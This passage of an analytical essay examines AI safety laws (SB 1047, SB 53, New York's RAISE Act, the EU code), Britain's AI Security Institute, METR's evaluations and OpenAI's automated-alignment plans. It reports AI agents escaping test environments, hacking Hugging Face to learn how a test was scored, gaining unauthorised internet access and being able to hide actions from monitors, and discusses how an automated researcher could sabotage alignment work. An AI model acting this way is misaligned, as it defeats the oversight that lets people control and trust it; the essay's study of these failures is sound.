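| Developers covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million for one model | Over 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Required | Required of the large companies |
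| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
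| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Several of these cuts came late. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, protected contractors who reported problems and set the maximum penalty at $10 million. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The final law mainly requires large companies to be truthful. They must publish their safety plans and follow them, but the state sets no standard for how good the plans have to be.

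In one respect SB 53 is closer to alignment research than SB 1047 was. It requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Alignment researchers had discussed these failures for years, and now a company that conceals one may be breaking the law. The duty to report deception only works if developers can detect it, which depends on technical work.

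Other reporting duties are weaker. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured.

Encode (the youth group's new name) and Economic Security were sponsors again, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists three groups that do technical safety research among the supporters: Redwood Research, Apart Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It also lists the state's labour federation, an ironworkers' union and Oakland Privacy. Anthropic supported the bill too, and the main industry associations opposed it.

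After the veto, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular in the safety community, asked whether the community should ally with other groups by backing one large bill that also dealt with jobs, actors' rights and existing harms. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, urged the community not to join unions and campaigners against misinformation in a general movement against AI. SB 53 was not such a broad bill, but it kept the unions' support. It also kept the plan for CalCompute, and gave labour organisations three of the fourteen seats on the body that would design it.

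### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lost its strictest rule in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law closely follows SB 53. It still requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, but it drops the ban. Encode campaigned for the RAISE Act too.

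Illinois' SB 315, of July 2026, revived the independent audit requirement, which will apply every year from 2028. This adds considerably to SB 53, under which developers largely report on their own conduct. It will also create paid work for the kind of evaluation company that Pi distrusts, and make it more important who pays the auditors and who checks them.

The European Union's approach is more demanding on paper. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, to bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents. They also agree to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they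 judge its risks acceptable, so a company might have to stop if its own assessment finds the risks too high. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from companies and civil society, and safety researchers helped lead the work. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in the safety community, was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

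### Rules about how to build, not whether

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that the laws regulate how companies build frontier AI but don't address whether they should. The history of the California bills gives them good evidence. In March 2024, SB 1047 prohibited a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe would remain after it had taken precautions. By August, the bill allowed developers to train such a model but not to release it or put it to ordinary use, although one clause about the safety protocol still mentioned a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" one. SB 53, which came eighteen months after the March version, allows a company to do both if it publishes the required documents.

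Safety groups sponsored SB 1047, the stricter bill, and legislators weakened its successor to satisfy the industry. The final texts are therefore better evidence of what Newsom would sign than of what the sponsors believed.

But even the strictest version covered only one kind of danger. If a developer could show that its model was unlikely to cause mass casualties or enormous damage, it could go ahead, however many people lost their jobs or didn't want such a machine to exist. Supporters presented this restraint as a virtue. An analysis of SB 1047 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection includes the argument that it would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases". On the texts alone, the inevitability version of the charge is largely right, because the bills assumed that companies would go on building more powerful AI and set conditions for doing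 so.

People can support such a bill without sharing that assumption, because a state legislature is a poor place to seek a worldwide ban and a modest law may be the most they can get. The Future of Life Institute backed both SB 1047 and SB 53. Less than a month after Newsom signed SB 53, the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. Redwood Research and Apart Research also backed SB 53, but their support for a disclosure law doesn't show whether they think anyone should build superintelligence.

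## Government safety institutes and independent evaluators

A law that relies on tests of frontier models is of little use if the government employs nobody who can run or check the tests. Britain was close to that position in June 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth arrived to chair a new AI taskforce. Its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Hogarth brought in more experts, including alignment researchers.

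### How Britain's taskforce became a security institute

The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce started with £100 million. It reported that within eleven weeks it had hired people with experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). David Krueger, who led an alignment group at Cambridge, helped plan its research. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, but also the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and a practising family doctor. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, argued that without tests by a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

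The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second report that recruitment was its hardest challenge, because companies were paying machine learning researchers far more than a government could.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) lists its three jobs: testing advanced AI, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The tests would cover four areas: misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; effects on society, such as discrimination or damage to democracy; the strength of a system's safeguards; and loss of human control.

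The institute could not compel a company to do anything. Ministers wrote that it was "not a regulator", that information-sharing would be voluntary, and that it would neither declare a system safe nor take responsibility for its release. They also accepted that testing alone would not make AI safe. Their answer was mostly more research, though some of it was meant to produce tools for regulators, such as ways to check whether a company is following the rules.

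By May 2024 the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It had evaluated over 30 models by the end of 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

The remit of the UK's AI Safety Institute narrowed as the institute grew. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the 2023 list of things to test had included biased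 outputs and discrimination. Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work would not change.

The US government also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name but kept staff who test models for dangerous abilities.

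### Testing by permission

In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind promised the taskforce deep access to their models, but by September 2026 that promise looked less secure. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although American organisations got access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The British government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But later that month Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might lose access to new models from both companies.

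Anthropic gave no reason for denying Britain access to its new model. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked it to withhold the model, but this was unconfirmed, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a *Financial Times* report. In June the American government had temporarily banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. According to the article, the government acted after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models worldwide for several weeks.

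The June ban shows that a government can act quickly on a technical finding if it has a law to use. The United States used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. AISI had no comparable power and could not even require access to the next model.

### METR and the path from a test to a decision

The best-known independent evaluator also came out of alignment research. Christiano co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The team looked for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly an AI's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep itself running. The team became one of the British taskforce's first partners, then left the center and took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies,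 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but the companies do give it free access to their models.

An evaluation is supposed to lead to a decision. Someone tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the company compares the result with a threshold it set in advance. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards or doesn't release it. In May 2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might give novices this kind of help, so the company released it with stricter protections. But the company sets the thresholds itself and can change them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next level of risk, including its warning signs, before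 it reached the level that required these protections. Anthropic had dropped part of that promise by the time it reached that level.

A case from 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research, leaving less time to prepare for each new danger. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May, partly using unpublished material from Anthropic. By August Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

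In results published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said they were around 12 times as productive as normal, since a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so. Its main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which METR warned may exaggerate real progress because the benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check.

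It is a matter of judgement whether this crosses the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors a few days before METR published that it "may imminently meet" the definition. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. If the threshold is a doubling caused by AI alone, which is the comparison Anthropic made in August, METR's central figures put the company just short of it, at four-fifths of a doubling, or about 1.8 times the old pace. But METR's range of error is far too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Other researchers doubted the estimate altogether, partly because Anthropic had removed so much evidence from the public version.

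The people who could respond to the result had very different powers:

- METR could publish, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. It cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.
- Anthropic could declare that it had crossed its own threshold and decide what to do about it. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, promised a report on where the company stood against its policy and on new safety measures.
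- California could fine Anthropic if it broke its published safety plan, but the state had no say in where the plan set the threshold.
- AISI could warn the government. In a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November, it wrote that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

Burnham released the letter the next day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI systems. He asked the companies to be open about their research and offered them AISI's help with testing. None of these steps obliged Anthropic to do anything. The head of a government had learned of the measurement within a month, but the decision it was supposed to trigger was still Anthropic's to make.

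According to Inc. Russia, AISI acknowledged to Burnham that developers set their own acceptable level of risk and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it. AISI planned to propose standards within weeks, but these would also be voluntary. Much of its evidence about automated research came from the developers' own figures.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to commission a regular review of the science of advanced AI, with Bengio in charge of the writing and AISI providing the secretariat. They took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* announced the first full edition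 in January 2025. That edition drew on 100 experts nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD.

The report summarises existing research and makes no recommendations. Governments that disagree about policy can still use a shared account of the evidence when they negotiate. A critic could complain that leaving out recommendations reduces a political problem to a scientific one. The IPCC doesn't write tax laws either, but people don't usually conclude that climate scientists treat global warming as a purely technical problem.

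The comparison with climate science is less favourable in other respects. AI changes so quickly that by October 2025 the writers had to publish an update between the yearly editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl could give exact scores for AI systems on several difficult exams, but conceded that effects on society are "harder to evaluate". This kind of assessment will tend to give most coverage to whatever researchers can measure easily, even if its writers care just as much about the rest.

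### What the institutes study besides dangerous abilities

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has always done some work on AI's effects on society. In 2023 the taskforce borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops new ways of governing technology, to help design "social evaluations". The institute has since run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*, and studied how the wording of a question affects how readily a model flatters the user. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on "societal resilience".

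The institute doesn't appear to publish a breakdown of its staff or budget by subject, so outsiders can't tell what share this work makes up. Most of the abilities it measured in its 2025 trends report were technical: hacking, chemistry and biology, software engineering, and the skills a model would need to act on its own. Even the persuasion and flattery studies examine how a model affects a user, so they would not show, for example, whether a company is using AI to weaken a trade union.

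AISI also funds outside research. In May 2024 the government announced grants of up to £8.5 million for work on how society's institutions and infrastructure can withstand the effects of AI. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for alignment research, with Anthropic among its backers. These programmes show a public body funding both societal resilience and alignment research, though two are too few to show how the institute divides its money. Anthropic's involvement will worry anyone who shares Pi's concern about companies shaping safety research, since AISI also tests Anthropic's models.

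### Public institutions or rule by experts

Defenders can point out that people who thought engineering was enough had little reason to leave well-paid jobs for the civil service. Those who did evidently held a view about institutions, that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. Christiano is a good example. He still leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail. But in his 2026 Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that developers should probably slow down now and called for shared safety standards and international coordination. His position is hard to reconcile with either the strong version of the charge or the inevitability version.

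His career also supports the critics' worry about a small circle of experts. He founded the center that METR came from, advised the British taskforce, and ran safety at the American institute, where he remains an adviser. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. None of this shows that he has acted improperly, but people who want independent evaluators of AI companies may fairly ask how many of them have worked for one another or for the companies.

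Most of the recruits also kept testing models after they joined the government. Hogarth wanted researchers there to have the same resources for safety work as researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Their move is therefore better evidence about who they think should test models than about whether the field neglects other subjects.

When AISI announced the invitation-only San Francisco meeting that Pi criticises, it did not make clear how it chose the guests or how anyone else could contribute. Pi notes that civil society groups were limited to events called the "AI Fringe" at the time of the British summit and afterwards. Even the French consultation, which Pi prefers, collected most of its views from Europe and America. The institute's tests are also partly secret. techUK (2024) explained that AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and publishes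 only selected findings. McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on similar grounds, saying that the missing details could help rivals speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot check whether they justify withholding a particular detail.

Kyle put the opposing view bluntly when he renamed the institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said his staff "are not politicians – nor should they be". "They are scientists", he said. Critics would rightly reply that choosing which risks count as serious is already political, but Kyle, an elected politician, made that choice himself. Ministers also moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, set its budget and decided what to do about its letter. The scientists have influence, particularly since AISI's technology chief, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI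 adviser in 2025, but they work for people whom voters can remove. "Rule by experts" therefore describes this arrangement poorly. A minister dropped the bias research that critics wanted, and companies, which voters cannot remove, decide whether to release a model.

Other critics want AISI to have more power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, published *Safety first?* before the second AI summit in 2024. It argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with each sector's regulators to test how systems behave in the settings where people use them, which would address the framing trap. It also wanted Parliament to replace voluntary access with legal powers.

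The inevitability version of the charge is stronger here, because nobody asked these institutes whether advanced AI should exist. British ministers even hoped that their institute's work would "pave the way for increased adoption". But a body that can measure AI could also help to enforce a ban. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes that Parliament outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence in Britain and make AISI the regulator. Its author had signed a call for an international prohibition. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but the measures that Burnham announced in November 2026 did not include them.

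## OpenAI's plan to have AI solve alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align a superintelligence. It set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research and then have it do much of the remaining work. Critics who say the field treats AI risk as an engineering problem can point to OpenAI's description of this plan as one of the clearest examples from a frontier lab.

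### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) begins with a call for "scientific and technical breakthroughs to steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". At the time, OpenAI used methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. OpenAI expected these methods to fail for a superintelligence because people can't reliably rate the work of a system much smarter than they are.

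OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured, spread over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and thought it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment until then. The company also invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, because "superintelligence alignment is fundamentally a machine learning problem".

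But even this plan did not treat AI risk as a purely technical problem. OpenAI wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require "new institutions for governance" as well as a solution to alignment. It said other teams were working on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, discrimination and overreliance on AI. In a footnote, it added that solving alignment would include convincing other researchers that it was solved.

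The allocation version fits much better. OpenAI gave the technical problem a deadline, two leaders and a fifth of its computing power, but gave the new institutions one clause. It also mentioned "related sociotechnical problems", on which it was consulting experts from other disciplines to "make sure our technical solutions consider broader human and societal concerns". This comes close to describing the solutionism trap, since OpenAI planned to add social concerns to a technical solution it had already chosen. (The announcement was partly a job advertisement for machine learning researchers, which explains some of the emphasis.)

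The inevitability version fits too. OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction, and admitted that nobody knew how to control it, but didn't discuss leaving it unbuilt. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued for that alternative the same month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

### How the automated researcher was supposed to work

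Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research that is meant to make later AI systems safe. OpenAI's version had four steps:

1. Train a model to do alignment research roughly as well as a person. Its trainers would often struggle to judge its answers, so other AI systems would help them, for instance by pointing out flaws. Researchers call this "scalable oversight". They would also study how far good behaviour carries over to tasks that nobody can check.
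2. Find out whether the model is trustworthy. Researchers would run automated searches for situations in which it behaves badly, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the tests. Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them.
4. Run the automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power. It would help to align a stronger system, which would help to align a stronger one still.

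Leike had given his reasons seven months earlier in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He used to picture a single solution to the whole alignment problem, but gave up this idea when large language models arrived. He now thought people only had to build a "minimal viable product", a system just good enough and safe enough to make more progress on alignment than they could. It wouldn't need knowledge of biology, skill at long-term planning, an internet connection or permission to run arbitrary code, and people could throw away any work they couldn't check. Leike thought this would be noticeably easier than aligning an AI that acted in the world like a chief executive.

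MIRI's 2017 plan also began with a limited AI, but that AI was meant to stop every other developer, while Leike wanted his to write research papers. His plan was much less alarming, but it did nothing to stop competitors from developing AI while the automated researcher worked.

### Can people check the work?

The main objection to the plan is that it needs a trustworthy AI before anyone has solved alignment. An automated researcher with the wrong goals would be well placed to do damage, since developers would use its results to build the next generation of AI. Leike acknowledged this, calling the research "a path for AI systems to try to gain power over humans". People would have to catch any sabotage or honest mistakes, possibly in work they only partly understood.

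Leike replied that judging research is easier than doing it. He compared it to football fans, who can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers, who can compare two phones without knowing how to build them. His best evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Researchers typically spend more than 1,000 hours on a paper, while its four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours assessing it. When the conference gave the same papers to separate committees, the committees agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

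That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree more than 60% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right, since they may share blind spots. Leike conceded that the evidence didn't prove that his principle holds for alignment research.

In a more direct test at OpenAI, people who used a model's criticisms of a text found 50% more flaws in it than people working alone. The effect was larger than Leike had expected, but the task wasn't especially hard for people, and the model wasn't better at it than they were. The plan depends on this kind of help still working when the task is too hard for people and the model is more capable than they are.

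Leike also pointed out that if nobody could judge alignment research, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. This is a good argument against distrusting research merely because an AI produced it. But human researchers rarely try to sabotage their readers, and Leike accepted that work designed to deceive may be far harder to check. For example, a malicious AI could hide a weakness in a new model by manipulating the random numbers used in training. People also couldn't safely run suspicious code to see what it did, so they might find it easier to write their own.

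This problem is more serious for some kinds of research than others. A computer can check a formal proof, so Leike suggested a theorem-proving system as an example of a safe and useful assistant. Other people can repeat an experiment. But if an AI proposes a new account of what it means for a superintelligence to be safe, people have to rely almost entirely on their own judgement to evaluate it.

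Leike also addressed the objection that alignment might fall behind if AI automates research. Most alignment research is ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code and training models, so an AI that can automate it can probably also automate the research that makes AI more capable. Leike answered that somebody would automate machine learning research anyway, which is the assumption Pi complains about. He also thought automation would let a company move chips from capabilities research to alignment research whenever alignment fell behind. He wrote that "additional resources are much easier to request" than a halt to work that colleagues are excited about.

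This last claim is a prediction about how companies behave. Leike was confident in the plan as a whole and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it was "pretty likely going to work". But the interview's summary also lists as a topic the many other actors who "have to do their jobs really well" for AI to turn out well. He evidently didn't think his team could make AI safe by itself.

### The missing computing power

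In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. The company disbanded their team, which was less than a year old, and gave its roughly 25 members other jobs.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. Its members could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. Nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

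These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company for speaking. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, and one said the team had lacked chips from the start. But Leike had publicly described a similar shortage, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

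In the resignation posts that The Blaze quotes, he said OpenAI should spend more effort on security, monitoring, preparedness and "societal impact", as well as alignment research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They planned to emphasize testing the models under development over theoretical approaches to future ones.

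Leike's prediction about resources failed at his own company. OpenAI's leaders had to divide a limited number of chips among research teams and products, and they gave most of the chips to other work. No alignment technique could have changed that decision. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, which would mean that a plan to protect humanity from superintelligence depended partly on one man's influence within the company. A binding contract, an independent board or a legal requirement might have helped protect the team's share.

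The team never had the means to try automated alignment research properly, so the episode provides little evidence about whether it can work. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, which has run its own experiment with automated researchers.

### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

OpenAI returned to the idea of an automated researcher in the autumn of 2025. The Information reported that its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to be able to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced research by March 2028.

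On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person in its research organisation worked. The median researcher's daily use of these agents would have cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

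These figures show heavy use, but the agents still needed a lot of help. Somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI made these measurements itself and used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

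OpenAI's goal has also changed since 2023, when Superalignment was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher. The company now wants an automated AI researcher that will advance both alignment and "deep learning", the methods behind more capable models. It argues that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is true, but someone will have to decide how many copies work on safety and how many on making AI more powerful, and a similar decision went against the Superalignment team in 2024.

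OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. It also doesn't assume that alignment will keep up with capabilities. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, was more pessimistic in November. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expected AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not quickly enough to match the possible acceleration in capabilities. He still wants an automated researcher, but doesn't expect it to be enough on its own for alignment to keep pace. A reader commenting on Leike's essay had raised the same worry in 2022.

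### The escapes and the pauses

Leike had imagined an automated researcher without an internet connection. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Alignment researchers had long worried about systems that try to maximize a score in this way.

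On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained its agents, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the company as moving resources towards safety, and OpenAI's figures partly support him. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the computing for experiments on its Astra models to test new safety and security measures.

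Restricting one model may do little to slow a company. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure research systems. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% during the following week. But researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concluded that computing power subject to new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". MIRI's draft treaty would leave less room for such shifts, because it would put every large chip cluster under inspection.

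In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing the weaknesses. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

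The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's defences during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

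The pauses are evidence that a frontier lab will sometimes stop, even to its own disadvantage. Leike had expected chips to be easier to get than a halt, and the opposite happened, though it took a break-in at another company to bring about the first pause. But the time-buying version of the charge describes both pauses accurately, because they gave engineers time to repair defences and ended when OpenAI was satisfied with the repairs. No government had the power to decide when training could resume.

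### OpenAI's turn to regulation

A year after opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2025) still warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed federal rules with CAISI as the main institution. OpenAI was therefore already interested in national regulation before the attack, but its demands became more urgent afterwards. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive.

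Pachocki argued for outside action in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September. He recalled realising in 2023 that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people within his lifetime, and now called for "extreme caution". He wrote that OpenAI would keep looking for technical solutions and hold back further scaling if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required".

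Three days later, the company's head of global affairs asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough", which comes close to denying the strong version of the charge. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. He also wanted international standards for when AI development should slow or stop. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, and it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. One would set up a system for approving independent safety assessors, and another would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

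Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked this change to the escapes. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the proposals resembled European rules that Brussels had just agreed to weaken.

OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting such rules. They would apply to a handful of large laboratories, so its competitors would have to be cautious too. OpenAI could also call for a law while continuing to train more powerful models. But a rule can be in a company's interest and still be a good one, particularly if competition makes everyone careless. A better test is whether OpenAI supports a specific federal bill that would limit what it can do. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that week, took a similar view in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He said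 the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### A limit even for aligned AI

In November OpenAI suggested basing a shared limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores mean better predictions. Under the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), companies would compare their models by perplexity and agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company says that transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

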